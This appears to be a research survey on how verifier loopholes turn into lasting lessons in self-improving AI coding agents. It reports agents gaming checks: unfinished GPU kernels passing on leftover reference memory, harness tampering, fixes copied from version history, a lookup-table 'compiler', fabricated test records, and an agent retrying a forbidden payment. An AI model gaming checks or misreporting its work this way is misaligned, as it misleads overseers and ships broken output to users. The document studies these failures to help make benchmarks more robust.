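# How verifier loopholes become lasting knowledge in self-improving AI agents

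## What does a self-improving agent keep from one task to the next?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run programs and look things up, then read the results and try again. Many agents start each task with nothing saved from the last one, but a self-improving agent carries something over. It may write a note about what worked, save code for reuse, rewrite part of the program that runs it, or supply its successful attempts as training data for the next version of the model.

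All of this depends on telling good attempts from bad ones. For code, the usual method is an automatic test, which runs the program on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they are incomplete, so a wrong program can pass. An agent that learns from whatever passes will then learn from that wrong program.

### From attempt to advice and back

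A self-improving agent works in a loop. It attempts a task, and something checks the result. The agent, or a second model working beside it, then condenses the record of the attempt into a lesson or a skill, a step known as distillation. A lesson is a piece of advice, and a skill is a procedure in text or code that the agent can follow again. The lesson or skill goes into the agent's memory, which keeps past attempts, lessons and skills between tasks (a store of skills alone is a skill library). When a new task arrives, a search step retrieves the items that look relevant and adds them to the model's prompt before the agent acts.

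*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current agent in enough detail to follow its loop prompt by prompt. The agent works on machine-learning competitions and on programs for graphics chips, and it attempts the same problem 50 or 100 times. Each round begins with a choice between trying a new approach, refining the best solution so far, and debugging it. A "skill picker" then compares the latest symptoms with a catalogue of skills, each with a short note on when it applies. The coder receives the task, the chosen skills, any standing rules and as much of the history as fits into 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and writes a solution. The benchmark's evaluator runs the solution and returns a score or an error. Finally, the skill writer reads the log and records any new skills it finds worth keeping.

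Tam and colleagues instruct the skill writer to compare attempts, explain why a successful one succeeded, and turn the decisive change into a general rule, leaving out raw code and using symbols in place of the task's own numbers. The template includes a place to explain a success but no place to question whether it was valid, although the team adds separate instructions against invalid shortcuts for graphics-chip tasks. In the coder's prompt, they describe the selected skills as "mandatory guidance".

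Tam and colleagues empty the library before each new problem, so lessons carry over only between attempts at the same problem. The agent in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) carries knowledge across tasks by keeping an archive of hundreds of working programs for graphics chips. Given a new task, it converts the code into a list of numbers that roughly represents what the code is about, finds the archived programs with the most similar lists, and shows them to the model as examples. New discoveries can also be added to the archive.

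### Three places to keep a change

An agent has more than one part that experience can alter. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the agent after $t$ rounds of change as

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\mathcal{S}_t, \mathcal{H}_t, \theta_t)$$

where $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the material the agent can draw on (notes, skills, tools, context), $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the program around the model that decides what happens in what order, and $\theta_t$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

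Text and code in memory are the easiest to change. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, set the pattern for skill libraries by saving working programs that later programs could call. Reflexion, also from 2023, had an agent write down what the feedback on a failed attempt meant and read those reflections before trying again.

An agent can also keep changes to its own program. It might move testing ahead of a resource-intensive rewrite, or require a second model to review each plan. Such a change affects every later task that uses the altered step. Zhou and colleagues cite Gödel Agent, which edits its own implementation, as an example.

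Training changes an agent most deeply because it alters the model itself. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, trained a language model on the worked solutions it produced that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. In the general pattern, called expert iteration, developers sample many solutions from a model, train it on the ones that pass, and repeat.

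Notes, code and weights differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. Someone can read a bad note and delete it. A bad change to the agent's program is also readable, and a developer can restore the old version if someone identifies the edit that did the damage. Weights contain no readable line to delete. Zhou and colleagues observe that training lets an experience shape later decisions without the agent ever retrieving it.

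Their account of how a change comes about applies to all three. Running the agent on a task yields a piece of software $z_t$, a record of actions and observations $\tau_t$, and feedback $f_t$. An update procedure $\mathcal{U}$ then proposes a new agent,

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{A}}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}_t, \tau_t, f_t),$$

which the system accepts or discards. The inputs are the old agent, the record and the feedback. Whether $z_t$ really does its job is not among them, except so far as the feedback or the record reflects it. If the feedback is wrong, the procedure has no other source from which to correct it unless the record happens to contain a clue.

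Nor does an accepted change have to be an improvement. Zhou and colleagues separate two quantities:

$$\delta_t(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{a} \big|\, p_{t+1}(a \mid x) - p_t(a \mid x) \,\big|$$

$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(\mathcal{A}_{t+1}, q; B) - s(\mathcal{A}_t, q; B)\big]$$

The first quantity, $\delta_t$, compares how the new and the old agent would act in the same situation $x$, where $p_t(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after $t$ rounds of change. It is zero when both agents would choose every action with the same probability, and it grows as their choices diverge. The second, $\Delta J_t$, is the average change in score $s$ over a range of tasks $\mathcal{D}$, with the same budget $B$ for both agents. A stored lesson can easily make $\delta_t$ large while $\Delta J_t$ is zero or negative. Whether a positive $\Delta J_t$ reflects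 real improvement depends on where $s$ comes from. If the same flawed check supplies both the feedback and the score, an agent that has learned to exploit the flaw will show a gain. The quantity of interest is true performance, which is success on the intended task, measured by a check that the agent neither sees nor controls.

Even a correct test shows only that one program works under the conditions tested. If the agent draws a rule from that program, it will apply the rule to tasks with other conditions, and the passing test is no evidence that the rule works there.

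### How a wrong solution passes

The verifier determines whether an attempt counts as a success. It may be a set of unit tests (small programs that run the code on sample inputs), a scoring program, another model acting as judge, or the agent grading itself. A wrong solution that the verifier passes is a false positive.

Some false positives are luck. Suppose two parts of a program must run in a fixed order, but the code doesn't enforce it. The program might pass one check because the parts happen to finish in the right order, then fail the next. Running the check again would probably expose an honest mistake like this.

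Some incorrect programs pass a test every time. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, give an example from the softmax function, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. Each row in the test they examined holds 393,216 numbers, so many of the right answers are about 0.0000025. The test tolerates errors of up to 0.0001, so it accepts zero for those answers, and a program that skips half the positions in its output passes. The program will pass again on later runs because the test never varies its input.

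A systematic gap like this is a verifier loophole, and a solution that passes because of one is an exploit, whether or not the agent intended it. Researchers more often call this "reward hacking", which suggests that the agent planned it. An agent could accidentally produce the half-empty softmax by writing a loop that advances two places at a time instead of one, a mistake human programmers also make. It could also find the gap by reasoning about the test and use it on purpose. The verifier's output would look the same in both cases.

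Exploits and lucky passes are both false positives, but exploits mislead an agent that learns from its record much more. A lucky pass leaves one misleading entry, which a retry is likely to contradict. An exploit gives the same good result on every retry, so in the record it looks like a reliable technique.

### A program that leaves its output unfinished

A kernel is a program written for a graphics processing unit (GPU), which runs thousands of small threads at once. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 tasks. The goal in each is to write a faster kernel that computes the same thing as a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The test harness runs both programs on random inputs, checks that their outputs agree and times them.

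Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found a flaw in this harness while training a model to write kernels. The harness ran the reference program immediately before the kernel under test, and the kernel reused the reference's GPU memory for its own output. A kernel that computed only part of the output would therefore still pass if that part was correct.

For example, suppose the correct output is eight numbers, and the reference program has just written them to GPU memory: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. The new kernel is allocated the same stretch of memory for its output, which hasn't been cleared. The kernel computes the first four numbers correctly and stops, so the last four places still hold the reference program's 5, 9, 2, 6. The harness compares all eight numbers with the correct output and finds no difference.

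The extreme case is a kernel that does nothing. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists such kernels among the common exploits its developers have seen. The problem is simple to fix once noticed. Baronio and colleagues run the tested kernel first, before there is an answer in GPU memory for it to reuse. Tam and colleagues keep the reference output in memory until the comparison is over, so that its space cannot be reallocated.

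Leaving work undone also pays. The score that Baronio and colleagues used for training is zero for a kernel that fails the comparison. For a kernel that passes, it is

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{t_{\text{PyTorch}}}{t_{\text{new}}}$$

where the fraction, the reference program's running time divided by the new kernel's, is the speed-up over PyTorch. Take a reference program that needs 2 milliseconds. A complete kernel that also needs 2 milliseconds scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. If writing half the output takes half the time, the unfinished kernel scores 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. Under the flawed harness the worse program looks much the better one.

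The flaw is real, but the rest of this example, including the lesson, is invented for illustration. An agent is optimising an operation that processes each number separately. Its eleventh attempt launches enough threads to cover the whole output. In the twelfth, it miscalculates and launches half as many, and the harness reports a correct result at twice the speed. A skill writer working from instructions like those of Tam and colleagues compares the two logs, finds the one change that mattered, and generalises it: "For element-wise operations on large arrays, launch half the usual number of threads; output stays correct and running time halves." The lesson agrees with the log. But the leftover answer, which explains the whole effect, isn't recorded in the log, so the writer can't state it as a condition.

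Some weeks later the agent has to write a kernel that brightens photographs for a website. Brightening treats each pixel separately, which matches the skill's description, so the search step retrieves the skill and the agent follows it. No reference program has run beforehand on the website, so the lower half of each picture shows whatever was left in GPU memory, which might be black or a strip of someone else's photograph.

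A few days after Lange and colleagues released their agent with its archive of working kernels, their company, Sakana AI, stated that the agent had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in an update to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). An archive that admits kernels because they passed evaluation would also admit kernels that passed by using the exploit. Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, describes existing benchmarks as open to exploitation and introduces a new one.

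An unfinished kernel does lasting harm through an agent's memory only if the wrong solution passes, the agent writes it down, the agent retrieves it during a later task, and the agent then follows it. In the illustration, any of these steps could have failed. Running the tested kernel first would have exposed the missing half. The skill writer might have credited the speed-up to a harmless change in the same attempt. The skill might never have matched a new task, or the agent might have retrieved it, noticed that half the threads cannot cover a whole picture, and ignored it. When the agent keeps its experience in weights instead, the record enters the training data and there is no separate retrieval step, but the trained model may or may not act on it.

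An error needs to pass the verifier and be written down only once, but the agent can then retrieve and follow it on any later task. If the agent retrieves a stored error with probability $r$ on a given task, and follows it with probability $f$ once retrieved, the chance that the error misleads the agent at least once in $n$ tasks is $1 - (1 - rf)^n$, assuming that the tasks are independent and nobody removes the error. If $rf$ is 5 per cent, an arbitrary figure, the chance is about 92 per cent over fifty tasks.

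## How often does a wrong solution pass the check, and does the share grow as agents optimise?

A stored error begins as a wrong solution that passed the check, so the quality of an agent's memory depends on the share of passing solutions that are wrong. A weak verifier raises that share, and so does a hard task, even when the verifier stays the same.

Suppose a verifier passes every correct solution and, by mistake, one wrong solution in ten. If an agent makes 1,000 attempts at tasks it solves correctly 90% of the time, all 900 correct solutions pass, and so do 10 of the 100 wrong ones. About 1% of the 910 passes are wrong. If the same agent makes 1,000 attempts at harder tasks, which it solves correctly only 5% of the time, all 50 correct solutions pass, and so do 95 of the 950 wrong ones. About 66% of the 145 passes are then wrong.

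In general, let $a$ be the true solve rate and $e$ the false positive rate, meaning the fraction of wrong solutions that the verifier passes. Correct solutions make up a fraction $a$ of all attempts, and they all pass. Wrong solutions make up $1-a$, and a fraction $e$ of those pass. Dividing the wrong passes by all the passes gives

$$\text{share of passes that are wrong} = \frac{(1-a)\,e}{a + (1-a)\,e}$$

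| True solve rate $a$ | Share wrong if $e = 0.01$ | Share wrong if $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 16% | 66% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |

If a verifier passes a fraction $e$ of wrong solutions and the agent solves a task with probability $a$, wrong passes outnumber right ones once $e$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$, which is close to $a$ for a hard task. For example, if the verifier passes one wrong solution in a hundred and the agent solves the task one time in a hundred, about half the passes are wrong. An agent that learns from its passes has little use for lessons about tasks it already solves nine times in ten. Lessons about tasks it rarely solves would help most, but they are the least reliable because more of the passes behind them are wrong.

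The formula assumes that $e$ is the same for easy and hard tasks and that no correct solution fails. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Team of the checks it uses to train coding agents, gives reason to doubt both assumptions. The team had a model judge whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Tasks judged poor were much more common among those a coding model never solved than among those it solved often. A test that doesn't match its instructions may pass wrong solutions or fail correct ones, and either mistake raises the share of passes that are wrong.

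Researchers seldom publish $e$. They usually count the wrong solutions among those that passed, which gives the share directly. An early example is *Reflexion* (2023), whose agent wrote its own unit tests, at most six per problem. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, 16.3% of the solutions that passed these tests were wrong. On HumanEval, a similar set, the figure was 1.4%. The model may have written weaker tests for MBPP, or it may have found the problems harder, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

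*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out $e$ for a language model acting as judge. The benchmark gives agents errands on a simulated smartphone, and the researchers labelled 450 runs by hand. The judge passed 83% of the successful runs, but only 53% of the runs it passed were successful, and it agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. These figures imply that it passed about a third of the failed runs. The benchmark's own verifier compares each change the agent makes, such as a message sent or an appointment moved, with a list of required changes that people wrote in advance. Of the runs it passed, 99% were successful.

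### Trying until something passes

Many systems let an agent retry until a solution passes. Retries make hard tasks more likely to produce a pass, but they don't change the share of passes that are wrong on any one task. With $e = 0.1$, a single attempt at the hard task above passes 14.5% of the time. Two attempts produce at least one pass on about 27% of such tasks, and sixteen attempts on about 92%. The additional passes come mostly from these hard tasks, where two passes in three are wrong.

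Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, worked out how this affects a model that samples many answers to a mathematics problem and then trains on a passing and a failing one. They consider a problem whose first pass arrives only on attempt $N$, so that the observed pass rate is $1/N$. The true pass rate is $a + (1-a)e$. Setting the two equal and solving for $a$ gives an estimate of how often the model really solves the problem:

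$$\hat{a} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1/N - e}{1 - e}\right)$$

Putting this estimate back into the formula for the share gives, as long as $1/N$ is larger than $e$,

$$\text{estimated share wrong} = \frac{e}{1-e}\,(N-1)$$

With $e = 0.1$, the estimate is 11% for a pass on the second attempt, 33% on the fourth and 78% on the eighth. It reaches 100% on the tenth, because the verifier's mistakes alone would produce an average of one pass in ten attempts, which matches the model's record.

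One pass in $N$ attempts is weak evidence about the true solve rate, so Rao and colleagues also repeat the calculation without relying on a single estimate. They assume at first that every value of $a$ is equally likely, update that distribution on the observed attempts, and average the share over the result. They prove that this average still rises with every additional attempt the model needed.

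They then tested the prediction on real answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model made up to eight attempts at each problem, and the verifier compared only the final answer with the reference. Mathematicians with doctorates graded 100 passing answers from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from. They rejected 28% of the answers to problems where the first two attempts included both a pass and a fail, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came between the fifth and the eighth.

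The share rises as predicted, but much more slowly than the simple estimate, which grows sevenfold between the second and eighth attempts. The graders were stricter than the verifier and rejected answers that reached the right number through unsound reasoning, so 49% isn't the share of final answers that were wrong. The stricter standard is arguably the relevant one for an agent that stores lessons, because a lesson describes the steps rather than the final number.

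Two language models graded the same kinds of answers, 1,000 from each group, and rejected a much smaller share than the mathematicians did. In the hardest group, one model rejected 24.4% and the other 12.6%, compared with the mathematicians' 49%. Using a model to remove bad answers that had passed the check would therefore have left many of them in place.

In a further experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with "0" on a fifth of the problems, so that only a wrong answer could normally pass. A Llama model hit the planted answer 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. The second figure is close to the 30% expected if each attempt had the same small, independent chance of landing on zero. More attempts were enough to produce the increase, without the model getting better at finding the error.

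### What audits of coding tasks find

In a typical coding benchmark, an agent tries to repair a bug that people have already fixed, starting from the software as it was before the fix. The repair is accepted if it passes the project's tests. These tests check the finished code and don't record how the agent arrived at it.

*The Verification Horizon* reviews what agents did on such tasks. Qwen-Turbo, the model under study, passed 59.99% of its attempts. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those passed, so about one in nineteen passing attempts involved a retrieved solution.

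Other shortcuts were more common but led to a pass less often. The agent tailored its code to visible tests in 30% of attempts, and only 51.62% of those passed. It tampered with the evaluation harness in 8.25% of attempts, and 41.47% of those passed. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the project histories, which may explain why searching those histories no longer helped. None of these comparisons adjusts for task difficulty, so an agent may have tampered more on tasks it was failing anyway.

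A retrieved fix is often good code, which the formula above wouldn't count as a wrong solution. The Qwen Team still treats it as a kind of false positive, because the agent got credit for solving a problem when it had looked up the fix. The code may work if the agent saves it to memory, but an agent that saves the method learns to look for a published fix, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

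Optimisation made these shortcuts more common. The team trained the model on test results alone, then evaluated it on three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Of all attempts, 28.57% passed and used a shortcut that the team's monitor recognised, while 40.22% passed without one. Roughly two in five passes therefore involved a shortcut that the tests couldn't detect. The pass rate could keep rising during training while the rate of clean passes fell.

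In a second training run, the team penalised the shortcuts and regularly added new ones to the monitor's list. Shortcut passes fell to 0.56% of attempts, and clean passes rose to 60.53%. But the same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to measure how often they occurred, so any pass that used a shortcut missing from its list would count as clean.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 passing attempts across five benchmarks to determine whether each pass was earned. They used one language model to judge each attempt and a second to argue against the first one's verdict. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31.

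The framework distinguishes cases where an agent exploited a check from cases where the check was merely weak. The judges recorded a violation only if they had evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific trick and that the trick affected the grade. In one case, the task revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent invented a constant and submitted a result calculated from it. The only justification for the constant was that the result began with those six characters.

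Other passes did not meet that standard but were still unearned. One agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, when the grading criteria required an existing one. Another said a web page had confirmed a painting's place on a list, although the text it had retrieved contained no list. Luo and colleagues attribute both passes to verifiers that checked too little, though in the first case the task description may also be at fault.

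Their violations are a narrower class than exploits, since an agent can exploit a loophole by accident. Intent matters to someone repairing a benchmark or assessing a model, but it has much less effect on what is stored in memory. If a verifier never checks where the tests are, every misplaced file will pass, and a skill writer reading the log has no reason to treat the location as wrong.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version of the repair benchmark, the violation rate rose steeply with newer models and then dropped. Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on tasks that all of them had passed, counting a task if any passing attempt contained a violation. The rate rose from 24% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% with Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra.

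Most of the change came from one trick, copying the finished fix out of the project's version history. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 84 times across the five benchmarks and GPT-6 Astra once. Some of the drop might have come from models failing tasks they could no longer cheat on, because the comparison excludes failed tasks. That effect is small for the Claude models, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. A larger uncertainty is that the researchers used existing records and didn't standardise whether an agent could reach the version history or the internet. The newer models may have behaved better or only had fewer chances to cheat.

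So a more capable model doesn't always exploit its checks more often. How often models do so also depends heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of tasks, and none of the Claude models with reported rates exceeded 5%.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

Audits depend on someone recognising a wrong solution that passed the check. Another approach is to give the agent one set of tests and keep a second set hidden. If the visible score improves and the hidden score doesn't, at least part of the apparent progress was an artefact of the visible tests.

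*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study by the company Weco AI, applied this to agents that revise a program over many steps. On 43 kernels from KernelBench, the agent could see how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete program for training a neural network and measured whether training became faster. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar puzzles, the agent saw its score on a limited set of cases, and the researchers held back the full set.

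Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each worked for 100 steps per task. In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the puzzle runs, the visible score improved on the starting point but the hidden score did not. Without countermeasures, the share of such runs on kernels was between 70% and 84% for all three models.

The problem grew during the search. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The researchers attribute this to agents finding most of the legitimate improvements early, after which the search increasingly selects changes that raise only the visible score.

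These figures overstate how many kernels were wrong. The study counts a case whenever the isolated kernel is faster but the full training program isn't. A correct kernel that doubles the speed of an operation taking 1% of the training time saves only half a per cent overall, which ordinary variation in timing could hide. The count therefore includes correct kernels that made no practical difference, as well as broken ones. Both kinds would mislead a skill writer who recorded a large speed-up, though only the broken ones would produce wrong results.

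The researchers also asked the agent to review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. On kernels, this lowered the rate from 78.5% to about 60% in the two most favourable settings but did not lower it in two others. On the puzzles, a review after every new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, the successor to that study, moved from small optimisations to whole programs. They set 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that exercise one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test does all three in a single query. The hidden tests add no requirements of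 their own, and for each task a reference program passes both sets. The measure is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the fraction of tests passed. Every model could reach nearly full marks on the visible tests, while the hidden scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none closed them.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size is only a rough guide, as it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

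The most extreme case came from a task to write a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the saved output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table. An agent that stored a lesson from this run would have learned from the table, even though the genuine compiler was also in its history.

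Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare, however. More often, agents built each feature separately and never made the features work together. One database passed all 15 visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to exploit the tests.

Human supervision doesn't remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues used a respected suite of more than 900 test programs to test a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The suite its developers had used contained only valid programs, so no test had required the compiler to reject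 an invalid one.

More search didn't reliably narrow the gap. With two of the three search methods the typical gap grew in later steps, and with the third it stayed roughly flat. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler, where the agent struggled to satisfy more demands on closely connected code.

### A lineage in which exploitation fell

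The results so far concern agents improving a solution. When an agent improves its own program, the results are mixed. The self-rewriting coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) fabricated records of tests it had not run, but a 2026 Weco AI experiment found that exploitation declined as an agent was rewritten.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. Each new version worked on a fixed set of research tasks with a fixed budget, and saw only a public score while it worked. The researchers then graded its chosen solutions on private data, and it replaced the current version only if its private grade was higher. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

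The researchers measured exploitation on GPU kernels, which had not been used to choose the rewrites. As in the earlier kernel study, the agent saw each kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers then ran the kernel inside a training program. They counted an exploit if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed in the training program or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The original agent exploited the measurement in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the version accepted at step 47 in 39%, and the version accepted at step 85 in 32%. A version that engineers had developed by hand over two years exploited it in 39%.

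This doesn't contradict the finding that exploitation grows over 100 steps. The earlier study followed a search through successive versions of a kernel, all chosen for their visible speed, while Srikanth and colleagues compared successive versions of the agent, each with only 20 steps per kernel. They also used a different model and a different definition of an exploit, so 32% and 73.8% aren't comparable.

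Selecting rewrites by a private score, separate from the public one, could explain the decline. If the public score had decided which rewrites survived, a version that was merely better at inflating that score could have won. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public score but lost on the private one. In SpecBench, by contrast, the fake compiler won because the winner was chosen by the visible score. Choosing by the hidden score would have kept the genuine compiler.

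Still, the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The version from step 85 also had a standing instruction that reminded the model of the private data and told it to prefer robust solutions. That instruction might have reduced exploitation by itself, however it got there. The rewritten agent also explored a wider range of approaches and worked from much shorter prompts. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't identify which changes lowered the rate.

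The evidence is also limited, because a fall from 55% to 32% of 38 combinations is a difference of only about nine combinations, all from a single lineage. A direct test would run several lineages from the same starting agent with the same instructions, choosing rewrites by public score in half of them and by private score in the rest. Even with rewrites chosen by private score, each agent would still choose among its own solutions by a score it can see. The best version in the lineage still exploited that score in about a third of cases.

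## How does a wrong solution get written down as a lesson?

After a wrong solution passes the check, a model still has to turn the log of the attempt into advice. That model usually has less information about the task than the agent had while working on it, and it treats the result of the check as correct.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes this step for an agent that does tasks on websites and repairs software. When the agent finishes a task, the language model that runs it also labels the attempt a success or a failure. If the label is "success", the model that writes the lessons is told to analyse why the attempt succeeded; if it is "failure", the model is told to find the cause and work out how to prevent it. It may write at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body, and must keep them general rather than tied to one website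 or request.

Ouyang and colleagues give the writing model the agent's own reasoning instead of the web pages the agent saw, because the pages are too long. If the agent misread a page, the writing model's input contains the misreading and little to check it against.

When the agent retrieves a lesson for a later task, it sees only the lesson's title and body. The full log stays on file, and the prompt doesn't include any information about how reliable the original judgment was. A lesson from a failed attempt that the judge passed therefore looks the same as one from a real success. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge's labels were right 72.7% of the time.

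The lessons still raised one model's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, from 40.5% to 48.8%. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of varying accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Success on the shopping tasks was about the same with labels between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest with perfect labels. But random flips scatter wrong lessons across unrelated tasks, while a loophole could produce many that are consistent with one another.

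### What distillation leaves out

A lesson has to be general to be useful on another task, and the model writing it can easily drop a condition that mattered. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this happens even when the lessons come from good solutions. In a simulated household, lessons from one kind of chore misled the agent on a similar one. The two chores differed only in whether the agent had to clean an object before putting it away.

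The loss also appeared on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. With the raw records of past solutions in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved 76.6% of the puzzles. When it condensed each record into a lesson, without seeing or editing earlier lessons, it solved 70.0%. When it could see and rewrite its earlier lessons, it solved 43.2%. Condensing alone therefore lowered the score by 6.6 points, and repeated revision lowered it by another 26.8.

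Raw records preserve conditions that a lesson omits. This is one reason Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, store only records and have the agent discard its distilled advice after each task. But a record can't include a condition the agent never observed, such as the leftover answer that let the unfinished kernel pass.

### Explaining a pass

An instruction to explain why an attempt succeeded assumes that it did succeed and that the log contains the reason. Suppose an agent's eleventh attempt fails and its twelfth passes, and the two programs differ in five places. Any one of the five changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible, which gives $2^5 - 1 = 31$ possible explanations. Chance or a gap in the check could also account for the pass. Someone would have to rerun the program with some of the changes undone to tell these explanations apart. A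 model that only reads the log has to guess, and it will tend to choose the explanation that sounds most plausible. A step that made no difference can therefore become a rule, as can a harmful step that the check failed to penalise.

Direct evidence of such guesswork comes mainly from failed attempts. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) reread old logs of agents that used Reflexion with GPT-3.5. On household tasks, the agents were told only whether they had succeeded. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct task description had appeared at the start of every attempt.

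These false reflections were rarely the only reason the agent failed. When Dixit and colleagues wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent immediately solved two of the 16 tasks but still failed the other 14. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, always named the right object, so errors this crude may be less common now.

More specific feedback seems to help. In programming exercises, a failed test shows which input went wrong. The agent got stuck repeating a reflection in 17% of the programming problems that needed one, compared with 32% of the household tasks. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so the feedback may not explain the whole gap. But when Dixit and colleagues extracted the failed actions from the household logs and gave them to the writing model, 86% of its reflections named the right object.

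A passed test gives the model that writes the lesson even less information than a failed one, which can point to a particular input. The pass doesn't show which step mattered, and the agent has less reason to check its work again because the task seems finished.

One response is to ask for more cautious lessons. In *RSIAgent*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tell the model that writes the lessons to claim a cause only where the evidence supports it and to preserve any uncertainty. The model also receives the full report of a separate verifier that inspected the computer directly. It then rereads the whole memory and narrows any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The agent did better with its memory than without it, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of these instructions.

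The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which requires every lesson to cite the past attempts that support it. This should discourage baseless generalisations, but it would do less against an exploit, because a lesson based on one could cite every attempt in which the exploit passed.

### The Self-Confirmation Trap

In many systems, the agent that made a mistake also decides what to learn from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, notes that such systems store a lesson based on the agent's own judgment, without separately checking whether it is true.

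In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call one result of this arrangement the Self-Confirmation Trap. Their example is an airline agent that must not accept travel certificates as payment for reservation changes. The agent tries to use a certificate anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. An agent that follows this advice will attempt the same forbidden payment.

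A stored lesson counts as a trap if the task's rules or feedback show that the agent made an error during the task, and the lesson endorses or justifies that error. An accurate note that the payment failed doesn't count. A false claim that first appears during distillation doesn't count either, so the share of traps understates the share of wrong lessons. A lesson can be a trap even if the attempt didn't pass. In the airline example, the agent received a clear rejection and explained it away.

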